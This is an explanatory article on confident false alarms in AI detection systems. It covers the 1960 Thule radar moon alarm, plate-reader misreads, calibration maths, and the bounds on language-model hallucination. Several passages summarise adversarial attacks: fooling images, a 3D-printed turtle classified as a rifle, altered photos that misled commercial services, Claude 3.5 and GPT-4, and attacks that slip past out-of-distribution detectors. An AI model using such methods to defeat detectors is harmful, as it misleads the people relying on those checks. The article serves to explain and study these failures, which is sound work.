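# Confident False Alarms: Misclassification and Hallucination in AI Detection Systems Used for High-Stakes Decisions

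## How a detection system turns a reading into an alarm

An AI detection system checks images, signals or text for something specific, such as a gun in a bag, a wanted person in a crowd, a tumour on a scan or a missile over the horizon. It consists of a sensor, a model that scores the sensor's readings, and a rule that turns scores into alarms. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm for something that isn't there. Many systems attach a confidence to each alarm, which is the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. This can be close to 100% even when the answer is wrong. The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. They might search a bag needlessly, which takes a minute or two, or they might shoot someone or launch a missile, which can't be undone.

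Confident false alarms are older than machine learning, and one of the best-known cases involved the moon.

### The moonrise alarm at Thule

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar station at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the warning system reported a possible Soviet missile attack. Thule was the first of three stations in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), and it sent its warnings to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado Springs. According to NORAD's records, the station had entered initial service on 30 September, five days before the alarm. Fully automatic operation did not begin until the following January.

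Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, written for the US Air Force's Air Defense Command, gives the fullest official account. Thule had four fixed search radars, each with a reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. They swept two fan-shaped beams across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees above it. A computer used the range, direction and speed of any object that crossed the beams to estimate its flight path and forecast where it would land. A former Thule technician recalls in *BMEWS* that the forecast appeared at NORAD as an ellipse on a map of North America.

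The moon crossed the lower fan first and the upper one some 20 minutes later. It is about 240,000 miles away, far beyond the range the radar was designed for, and that distance helped to cause the error. A radar measures range by timing its echoes. An echo from 2,500 nautical miles, the limit of the search radars' range, returns in about three hundredths of a second. The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the engineer Brainerd Holmes, and on the screens it looked just like an echo from a much nearer missile. If a radar has sent out more pulses in the meantime, it can match a late echo to the wrong pulse, which makes a distant object seem close.

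The alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest at the time. But the computer produced no impact predictions, and Ray writes that NORAD's staff therefore treated the alarm as false. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues give the same reason in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department, and add that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, also treated it as false. An investigation then confirmed that the moon was the source, and engineers added a filter that kept its echoes out of the computer. The 20-minute gap between the fans was also odd, since planners expected a missile's whole flight to last 33 to 46 minutes, though neither history mentions anyone remarking on it.

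Popular versions are more exciting and agree less with one another. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, a press report from a little over a year later, mentions one missile. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* mentions dozens. Time's *Television Actuals* mentions more than a hundred and describes a television re-creation in which officers consider advising Washington to retaliate. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* adds that the sister stations in Alaska and England could not confirm the contact. They could not have confirmed it because the Alaskan station did not enter service until 1961 and the English one until 1963.

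Another popular detail is that Slemon, the Canadian air marshal in charge, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. The story was in print by the following year, in Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), and it may well be true, but it does not appear in the official accounts of the night.

The famous figure of 99.9% certainty needs the same caution. It appears in Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Ray records an alarm level but no percentage, so the figure may be a later translation of "level five". Wright also notes that accounts differ on whether the officers stayed calm or nearly panicked. The official histories suggest the officers stayed calm. Ray was writing for an interested party, but Wainstein and colleagues were writing a classified study and had no public to reassure.

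### From sensor to action

Current detection systems follow much the same steps as the one at Thule. A sensor takes a reading, and a model scores how strongly it indicates what the system is looking for. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm. A person is supposed to check the alarm, and someone then decides whether to act on it. At Thule, the computer misinterpreted the echo, and the error passed through every later stage until officers noticed that a piece of the expected evidence was missing.

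They had less information than the designers had intended because Thule's planned tracking radar was not finished. That radar could lock onto a single object, and one of its purposes was to reduce false alarms. Money was short, so construction started only in October 1960 and finished the following July.

People choose the threshold. Lowering it catches more real threats but also causes more false alarms. No setting prevents both missed threats and false alarms unless the model scores every real threat above every harmless input, which rarely happens in practice.

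Engineers worked out how a ballistic missile moves and wrote the Thule computer's rules by hand. In most current systems, the score comes from a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The classifier learns its rules from examples.

To build a classifier, developers first collect examples, say 100,000 X-ray images of bags, and label each one "handgun", "phone" or "umbrella". The classifier is a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At first the weights are more or less random, so its answers are too. For each training image, the training program compares the classifier's answer with the human label and works out which small change to each weight would have made the correct label more probable. It makes those changes and repeats the process with new batches of images many thousands of times. The developers then test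 the classifier on labelled images that they kept out of training. A good result shows that it can handle new images of the same kind, but is little evidence that it can handle other kinds.

For each image, the trained classifier calculates one raw score per class. Raw scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities. If there are K classes with raw scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is:

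pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Suppose an image gets raw scores of 6 for "handgun", 2 for "phone" and 1 for "umbrella". The exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5. The classifier therefore reports "handgun" with a confidence of 403.4 / 413.5, or 97.6%.

The formula can contribute to false alarms because its probabilities always add up to 100%. Unless the developers have included a class for "something else", the classifier has to divide that 100% among its classes, so a hairdryer must come out as a handgun, a phone or an umbrella. The probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of −4, −8 and −9 also give 97.6% for "handgun", although all three are low and could mean that the image looks like none of the classes. Because the formula uses exponentials,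 even a modest lead gives a probability close to 100%. With two classes, a lead of 6.9 is enough for 99.9%. The next section explains why strange inputs so often produce such leads.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

A detection system can produce four outcomes, depending on whether the target is present and whether the system raises an alarm. The invented counts below are for a detector that scans 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain a weapon.

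| | Weapon present | No weapon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 90 (true positives) | 99 (false positives) | 189 |
| **No alarm** | 10 (false negatives, or misses) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,811 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that set off an alarm, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The predictive value is the share of alarms that are real, here 90 out of 189, or about 48%. People often confuse the two, and a vendor can truthfully advertise a 1% false positive rate for a detector whose alarms are wrong more than half the time. A guard who has just heard the alarm needs the predictive value. It depends on the share of bags that contain weapons, so it changes from one building to the next even if the detector stays the same.

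Neither figure takes the model's confidence into account. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the actual frequency of correct answers. A well-calibrated model is right nine times in ten when its confidence is 90%. If the detector in the table had attached 95% confidence to each of its 189 alarms, about 180 of them should have been real, but only 90 were. The detector would be badly overconfident, even though it finds nine weapons in ten.

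Calibration describes a large group of answers, so nobody can check it from a single alarm. Checking it also requires a record of past cases whose true outcomes are known. The 99.9% figure in the Thule story, if a machine did produce it, cannot have been based on such a record, because the station was five days old and there had never been a missile attack on North America.

### Unusual inputs, wrong labels and invented objects

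Developers measure false positive rates and calibration on test data, and the results hold for inputs that resemble that data. Researchers call an input "out-of-distribution" if inputs of its kind were absent or very rare in the training data. The moon was a comparable input in 1960. The Air Force's requirement of November 1957 had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena but, as Wright points out, nobody had considered the moon.

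Ray describes later spurious reports at Thule caused by vehicles driving near the reflectors and by test equipment, and then alarms set off by satellites and their fragments. The engineers fixed each fault after it appeared, and they could do so fairly quickly because they had written the rules and could add another. A trained classifier has no single rule to correct. Developers usually add examples of the new input and retrain it, and then they have to check that nothing else has become worse.

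An input can be unusual for a detection system and still look ordinary to a person. Schneier, in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, relays the account of a writer whom police detained in a borrowed Range Rover. The car had a New Jersey plate with a small number between the larger characters, "34 10 DTM". The stolen plate was "34 03 DTM", but the police record contained only "34 DTM", and the cameras also missed the small number. The system therefore reported a match. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm, lists two plate-reader cases from June 2026 in which police stopped automobile journalists in Range Rover test vehicles, one in Minnesota and one in Nebraska. A system that cannot read part of an input will make the same error wherever that input appears.

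Misclassification means giving a real input the wrong label, and it happens even with ordinary inputs. On 11 April 2024, a licence-plate camera in Toledo, Ohio, photographed a red Dodge pickup truck and flagged it to police as stolen. Officers stopped the driver, Brandon Upchurch, and a police dog attacked him. According to the statement published with the police video, *Albion and Hood K-9 Contact 04/11/2024*, further investigation showed that the camera had misread the plate. Plate readers check each number against a list of vehicles reported stolen, so a misread number that matches the list sets off the same alarm as a correct reading.

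Atlanta Black Star's *What Is All You Doing, Man?* reports that the stolen car was a tan Chevrolet Malibu, but the police stopped a red pickup. New York Beacon adds that an officer read the truck's number to a dispatcher, who replied that it was not the stolen one. NORAD's officers had held back when they noticed what was missing, but the Toledo police went ahead with the stop despite plain evidence against the alarm. Upchurch sued and later agreed to a settlement.

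Hallucination differs from misclassification in that a generative model describes content that its input does not contain. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, does not have to choose from a short list of classes. It generates a description word by word, and it may describe a man holding a pistol when the picture shows an empty corridor. The errors in Toledo and Thule were misclassifications because the plate and the moon's echo were both real, but the systems misidentified them.

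The distinction matters both for repairing the system and for checking an alarm. After a misclassification, the checker can look at the object again, which may settle what it is. If the system hallucinated, the checker has to establish that nothing was there, which is harder if the camera has moved on or the supposed gunman could have left the frame. A guard can't tell from the alarm alone which kind of error, if any, lies behind it, because the screen shows the same "handgun, 98%" whether the camera caught a real pistol, a hairdryer or an empty corridor.

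## Why classifiers are confident about inputs they have never seen

A classifier that has never processed an image of a hairdryer may label one "handgun" with 98% confidence, when ideally its confidence would be low. Training it on more images of handguns, phones and umbrellas does not necessarily fix this. The problem comes partly from what training rewards and partly from how the scores are calculated.

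### Features that separate the classes

A guard wants to know whether the object in a bag is a handgun, but the classifier only calculates how much better "handgun" fits the image than "phone" or "umbrella" does. It estimates p(y|x), the probability of class y given the image x, without estimating p(x), the probability of encountering such an image at all. It therefore can't lower its confidence when an image is unusual.

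Training further narrows the features a classifier responds to. Suppose only handguns, of the three classes, have a short barrel set at an angle to a grip. A classifier that responds to this outline alone will label every training image correctly, and further training will do little to make it respond to a trigger as well. A hairdryer has much the same outline, so the classifier may label it a handgun.

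Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, saw signs of this when they ran an automated search for images that a thousand-class classifier would label with high confidence. People could not recognise most of the images, but once they knew the class, they could often see what had produced the score. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many of the images repeated a single detail. Confidence often fell slightly when the researchers removed some of the copies, even though a picture with many rows of buttons looks less like a remote control than one with a few.

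Their leading hypothesis was that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, while the training images occupy only a small part of it. The region assigned to "starfish" can then extend far beyond anything that looks like a starfish, and images deep inside it, far from the boundary with any other class, get the highest confidence.

Adding a class for "none of these" is a limited remedy because developers have to supply its examples, and they can only include things they have thought of. In 1957, for example, the Air Force anticipated that meteors could cause false alarms but did not consider the moon.

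### Scores that grow with distance

A small invented example shows how the arithmetic contributes. Suppose a satellite watches for missile launches with a classifier that uses a single measurement, the infrared brightness b of a spot on the ground. In the training data, ordinary background has a brightness below 1.5 and launches fall between 2.5 and 4. Training settles on a raw score of 3b − 6 for "launch" and 0 for "background", so softmax gives:

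p(launch) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(3b − 6))]

| Brightness b | Raw score for "launch" | Confidence in "launch" | Confidence if all raw scores are divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 73.1% |
| 6 | 12 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |
| 14 | 36 | almost exactly 100% | 99.9994% |

The first two confidences in the third column are sensible. A brightness of 2 lies midway between the two groups, and 3 is typical of a launch. But sunlight glinting off a cloud, which set off a Soviet missile warning in 1983, might give a reading of 6. That is brighter than any launch on record and far from every training example. An engineer might take it as a sign that something was wrong, but the classifier is nearly certain that it is a launch. The straight line that separates the two groups extends beyond the training data, so the classifier's confidence keeps rising as the glint gets brighter.

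Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very large family of neural networks behaves in this way. A ReLU network is a chain of weighted sums in which a simple function, the ReLU, replaces every negative intermediate result with zero. Take almost any input x and multiply all its numbers by a factor α. The theorem is that, for some class k:

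p_k(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

Scaling an input up far enough brings the classifier's confidence in one of the classes arbitrarily close to 100%. The theorem requires that no two classes have raw scores that change in exactly the same way within a region of the input space. Hein and colleagues found it hard to imagine a normally trained network that would violate this condition.

The proof works by following a straight line outwards from zero:

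1. Weighted sums and ReLUs produce only straight pieces. The network therefore cuts the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region the raw score of class k follows a linear formula, v_k·x + a_k.
2. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line which leaves one of them can't enter it again. As there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually reach one that it never leaves.
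3. In that last region the raw score of class k at the point αx is α(v_k·x) + a_k. The class with the largest v_k·x pulls ahead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax converts a lead that grows without limit into a probability that approaches 100%.

The word "almost" in the theorem covers the rare directions in which two classes tie exactly for the largest v_k·x.

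Temperature scaling, a common way to reduce a classifier's overconfidence, divides all the raw scores by a constant T before softmax. It can't fix this fault, because a lead that grows without limit still does so after division by any constant. In the last column of the table, T = 3 lowers the confidence for the glint at 6 to 98.2%, but a glint at 14 gets 99.9994% again, and confidence in a typical launch drops to 73.1%. Rejecting answers below a minimum confidence doesn't help either, because these wrong answers have very high confidence.

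Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also examined, don't have this problem. In these networks, a training example's influence on an input's scores fades with distance, so an input far from all the examples gets a confidence of about 1/K for each of K classes. Hein and colleagues called proving a similar result for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

### From the theorem to real images

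The theorem assumes that input values can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, usually written as 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on standard image collections, including CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes.

They multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then clipped the multiplied images to the valid range, and the network still classified 99.9% of them with more than 95% confidence. Limiting the input range therefore gave little protection. In the satellite example, a sensor that can't register anything above 6 would still allow the 99.9994% result.

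They also measured the network's average confidence on several kinds of image it had not trained on, including photographs of house numbers and images from CIFAR-100, a collection similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred other classes. The last two columns below are for networks they trained from scratch with noise images mixed in, penalizing any answer on the noise images except equal confidence in all ten classes. For the last column, they also searched around each noise image during training for the version that got the highest confidence.

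| Images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Training with worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

With ten classes, 0.100 is the lowest confidence possible, so both kinds of retraining lowered confidence on plain noise as far as possible. The stronger kind also worked on most of the altered noise, and neither made the network noticeably worse at its original task. On CIFAR-100, however, average confidence was 0.764 both before and after the stronger retraining. A minimum confidence set to accept 95% of familiar images would also have accepted 71.5% of the CIFAR-100 images before that retraining and 71.1% after it.

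The CIFAR-100 row is the better guide for detection systems, because their inputs include ordinary objects that look somewhat like the target, such as hairdryers, and are seldom pure noise.

Adding a specially designed extra class can prevent the arbitrarily high confidence that the theorem describes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this class dominates the original ones once an input is far enough from the training data. The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar inputs that are closer to the training data, such as a hairdryer.

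The theorem does not cover vision transformers, a newer design that cuts an image into patches and compares them with one another. These networks use smoother functions than the ReLU and keep rescaling their intermediate results, so their raw scores need not grow without limit. They can still be nearly certain, because that only requires one class's raw score to be modestly higher than the others. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) compared two convolutional networks with a vision transformer in *SPOOF* and found that the transformer was the easiest to push to near certainty with meaningless images.

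### Backgrounds and borders

Some features, which researchers call shortcuts, separate the classes well but have nothing to do with the object. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs. Dermatologists had put a ruler beside the lesions they already suspected were cancerous.

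Carter and colleagues measured how little of an image a classifier needs. Their program blanked out pixels step by step, each time choosing those that mattered least to the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-10, networks still gave the same answer with at least 99% confidence when, on average, less than 5% of the pixels remained. Four volunteers who tried to classify 100 of these nearly empty images got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see whole images.

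On the larger photographs in the thousand-class ImageNet collection, a widely used classifier needed an average of 9% of the image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often outside the object and clustered along the image's borders. For a pizza, they were on the plate and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were patches of sky.

A standard accuracy test would not expose this, because the test photographs come from the same collection and contain the same shortcuts. Carter and colleagues supported the point by training new networks on only the surviving 5% of pixels. One design scored 92.5% on test images reduced in the same way, matching its score on whole images. This evidence is limited because an earlier network had selected the pixels, so their positions alone may reveal that network's answer. The confident answers on nearly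 empty images don't depend on that experiment.

The surroundings alone may set off a detection system's alarm. If most training pictures of mobile missile launchers show them on desert tracks, the system may report a launcher in a picture of an empty track.

Two remedies helped somewhat. The first was averaging the answers of several networks, since each relied on different pixels. When images were reduced to the pixels one network relied on, that network classified them with 94.8% accuracy, but others were less than 30% accurate, even a second network of the same design. The second remedy was hiding a random fifth of the pixels during both training and use, which raised accuracy on blurred and otherwise degraded images by about six percentage points but slightly lowered it on clean ones. Carter and colleagues did not regard either remedy as a substitute for better training data.

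### Calibration on familiar data

The network in Hein and colleagues' experiment was somewhat overconfident even on familiar images, with an average confidence of 94.9% and an accuracy of 91.1%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that such gaps were widespread and often much larger.

They measured them with the expected calibration error. This sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence (conf) and the share of correct answers (acc), and averages the gaps. Bins with more answers count for more. For n answers, of which n_m fall into bin m:

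ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

The bag scanner raised 189 alarms at 95% confidence, and 90 of them were real. These alarms would form a single bin with a gap of 47 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had calibration errors, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 4 to 10 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an error of 16.5 points, while a five-layer design from the 1990s had 4.9, although the larger network was more accurate. Calibration errors grew as networks got deeper and wider, and as developers used less weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause, but they gave a plausible explanation. Training penalises a network by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct class. Once the network classifies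 nearly all the training images correctly, training can lower the penalty further only by raising confidence, say from 99% to 99.9%. The network then remains confident on new images, even though it gets a fair number of them wrong. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

To apply temperature scaling, developers take labelled images that they kept out of training and pick the T that gives the most accurate probabilities on them. For the handgun with raw scores of 6, 2 and 1, a T of 2 would reduce the confidence from 97.6% to 82.1%. The classifier's answer stays the same because the order of the classes doesn't change. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3.

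### Calibration after a shift

The method assumes that later images come from the same source as those used to choose T. If they don't, the error can return unnoticed. Suppose a scanner is well calibrated, so about 900 of every 1,000 answers given at 90% confidence are correct. Passengers then start carrying a new model of hairdryer, and 300 of the next 1,000 answers at 90% are hairdryers labelled as handguns. If the other 700 answers are as reliable as before, about 630 of them are correct. Accuracy has dropped to 63%, but the screen still shows 90% because T is fixed and the formula doesn't account for the new hairdryers.

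Newer classifiers handle some shifts better. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older image models with three newer ones and found that the newer ones tended to be underconfident on familiar ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 9.4 points, mostly because its confidence was too low. On a second set of photographs, which other researchers collected later by the same procedure, calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

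This improvement is partly a coincidence. A shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, and in the newer models the rise cancelled out some of the initial underconfidence. Developers who corrected the underconfidence first would lose this offsetting effect. For EVA, one of the newer models, temperature scaling made calibration worse on badly degraded images, by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of damage and 3.4 at the highest.

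The gains did not carry over to medicine either. Hekler and colleagues adapted some of the models to four kinds of medical image. When they degraded the skin photographs, calibration error again rose with the error rate in both new and old designs. They concluded that the earlier robustness came from training on huge numbers of similar pictures, not from the designs. Few pictures of missile launches or rare diseases are available for training.

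Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, ran a broader comparison of 420 models on eight tasks. They tested realistic shifts, such as a different hospital scanner, another way of staining tissue or cameras in new places. Models that started from a large general-purpose image model were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and averaging several models also improved calibration. Adding a small number of unrelated pictures, photographs of textures, to the images used for calibration helped single models but tended to do harm when several models were averaged. Better calibration after a shift often meant worse calibration on familiar data.

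The most recent calibration figures look good. In *M-PFT* (2026), classifiers built on models trained on images and text together had an average calibration error of 3.92 points across four shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches and artworks. The best method reduced it to 2.03.

Such figures are of limited use to the operator of a detection system for two reasons. The error is an average, so it can be 2 points even if one answer in fifty is wrong at 99% confidence and the rest are perfectly calibrated. More importantly, the shifted images still belong to one of the classes. The classifier can label a sketch of a panda correctly, but a handgun detector with no class for hairdryers has no correct label to give one, so good calibration on sketches is only weak evidence of good calibration on hairdryers.

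### False alarms caused on purpose

The strange inputs described so far arose by accident, but someone who wants a false alarm can search for them. Nguyen and colleagues produced patterns they called fooling images, including some that look like television static but that a classifier labelled as a motorcycle, among other things, with more than 99% confidence. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the search soon produced images with a median confidence of 99.99%. For the thousand-class ImageNet network, the median was 88.1% with regular patterns but only 21.6% with irregular, static-like images. Some fooling images also fooled a second network that was not used in the search. Averaging three different networks did not prevent the attack, and the search still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

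Nguyen and colleagues then tried the "none of these" remedy by putting the fooling images into a class of their own, retraining the networks and searching for new ones. This did not help the digit reader, even after 15 rounds. But the ImageNet network's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, which suggested the remedy might work for larger networks and more varied photographs.

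Later results are less encouraging. Gupta and colleagues made images that were almost entirely black, with at most a few per cent of the pixels altered. Median confidence on these images was still 98.0% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 99.6% for the vision transformer, which they fooled for all 1,000 classes. Retraining with an extra class protected ResNet-50 well against one older type of fooling image, but it protected neither network against the new type. After retraining, the new images took more attempts to make, but median confidence on them was above 99.7% for both networks.

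A security guard would reject an alarm triggered by a black image, but attacks that leave the picture looking normal are harder to catch. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) tested such an attack on a physical object, a 3D-printed toy turtle whose surface pattern they had altered but which people still recognised as a turtle. In 100 photographs from many angles, a standard classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, something else 16 times and a turtle twice. The same classifier labelled an unaltered print correctly every time. The researchers had picked "rifle" at random, but they had full access to the classifier, which an outsider would not normally have.

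Later attacks worked without such access. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), four commercial image-search services matched altered photographs of pizza and bread to chickens. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4, two general-purpose AI models of the time, also described chickens, and GPT-4 described a wire fence as well.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images to the training data with their correct labels. It works only partly and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 models hardened this way. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.3% of images attacked by changing each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. The best unhardened model scored 99.5% on ordinary images. The hardened model therefore makes about six more errors per hundred ordinary images, and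 it still misclassifies about one attacked image in four.

Classifiers are harder to protect from attack when the photographs are larger. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a set of hardened ImageNet classifiers that were 70% to 79% accurate on unaltered images and 39% to 54% accurate under a standard set of attacks, which could change each pixel by less than 2%. Somebody who paints a pattern on a truck or a roof has no such limit. However, these tests count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, and causing one particular false alarm is harder than causing any mistake at all.

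Adversarial training did not remove the shortcuts either. Carter and colleagues found that a network trained this way also gave confident answers from a few scattered pixels. Developers can add software that flags unusual inputs before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. But in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) warn that attackers can manipulate an input so that leading versions of this software accept it as familiar.

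## How language and vision models report things that are not there

When a vision-language model reports a gunman in an empty corridor, it can also describe which hand holds the pistol and which door he is walking towards. These details make the report more convincing, although they have no basis in the image either.

### Writing a finding word by word

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In post-training, they adjust its behaviour with worked examples and rewards.

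The usual design for handling pictures adds a vision encoder, a second network that turns patches of the image into numbers. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes how a learned projection converts these numbers into the form the language model uses for words. The converted image comes before the user's question, and the model continues the text from there.

The model chooses each word based on the image, the question, and the text it has already written. Suppose it has begun a security report with "The man is holding a". In the reports it learned from, the next word was often the name of a weapon. If the image is dark or blurred, that pattern can outweigh the visual evidence, and the model may write "pistol" even if he isn't holding one. It can then easily go on to describe how he is gripping it.

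The model's probabilities are also hard to use. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of one exact wording, but a guard needs the probability that there is a gun, however the model phrases it. If the model gives 30% to "a man with a pistol", 25% to "a man holding a handgun" and 20% to "an armed man", its total probability for a gun is at least 75%. There are far too many possible phrasings to add up all their probabilities. Asking the model for its confidence doesn't solve this, because an answer such as "98% certain" is also generated text and may not match how often the model is right.

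Post-training can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a 2023 OpenAI chart for GPT-4. The model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards.

The simplest error of this kind is object hallucination, in which the model mentions an object that is not in the picture. Ben-Levi and colleagues name two standard tests for it. CHAIR, from 2018, counts the objects in a generated caption that are missing from the image. POPE, from 2023, uses yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects are present. Some of the absent objects are ones that usually accompany something in the picture, such as a fork beside a plate. A weapon detector could similarly report a gun when the image shows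 only a holster. Later tests cover invented attributes and relations, which can matter as much to a guard who needs to know whether a rifle is in someone's hands or in a rack behind them.

### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, proved a link between misclassification and hallucination. To generate only true statements, a model must implicitly judge whether each candidate statement is true. If it judges badly, it will also generate errors, and the proof gives a minimum for how many.

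Take a set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Now set a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. The language model can serve as the classifier for this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Call the share of items it gets wrong err_iiv, and call the probability that the model's own output is an error err. Then:

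err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, roughly measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model generates the statements it accepts and how often they occur in the source. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model with a large gap could lower its training penalty just by rescaling its probabilities.

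Suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of 1,000 people, 800 of which appeared in its training text. It mentions everyone equally often, gives the correct date for those 800 people and picks a date at random for the other 200. With 365 possible dates per person, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The model assigns each of the 800 correct dates from its training text a probability of 1/1,000, which is above the threshold of 1/364,000, so it accepts them. It assigns every date for the other 200 people a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so it rejects them all, including the 200 correct ones. It therefore misclassifies a fifth of the valid half and none of the error half, which makes err_iiv 10%. The model is calibrated, so the bound is 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual error rate is 19.9%, since a random guess is occasionally right.

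The general proof adds up the two kinds of mistake on the test. If the classifier rejects valid statements, a calibrated model must generate rejected statements equally often. Each rejected valid statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have a probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the rejected output must be errors. If the classifier accepts some errors, each has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates them at least as often as they appear in the error half of the test. The bound includes a factor of 2 because each half of the test has a weight of one half in err_iiv.

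*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the result for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen.

The main formula gives nothing for a detector that must answer "weapon" or "no weapon", because |V|/|E| is then 1. Kalai and colleagues proved a separate bound for questions with C possible answers, exactly one of which is correct:

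err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Here opt is the lowest error rate on the Is-It-Valid test that any model of the same design could achieve. With two possible answers, the bound is err ≥ opt. Replacing a classifier with a model that writes its answer therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty of classification.

These results don't make hallucination inevitable. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never make an error, though it would be useless and badly miscalibrated as measured by δ. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, lists inevitability as a common misconception because models can abstain when uncertain.

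### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach models to abstain more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide, a hallucinated answer could still score higher than "I don't know".

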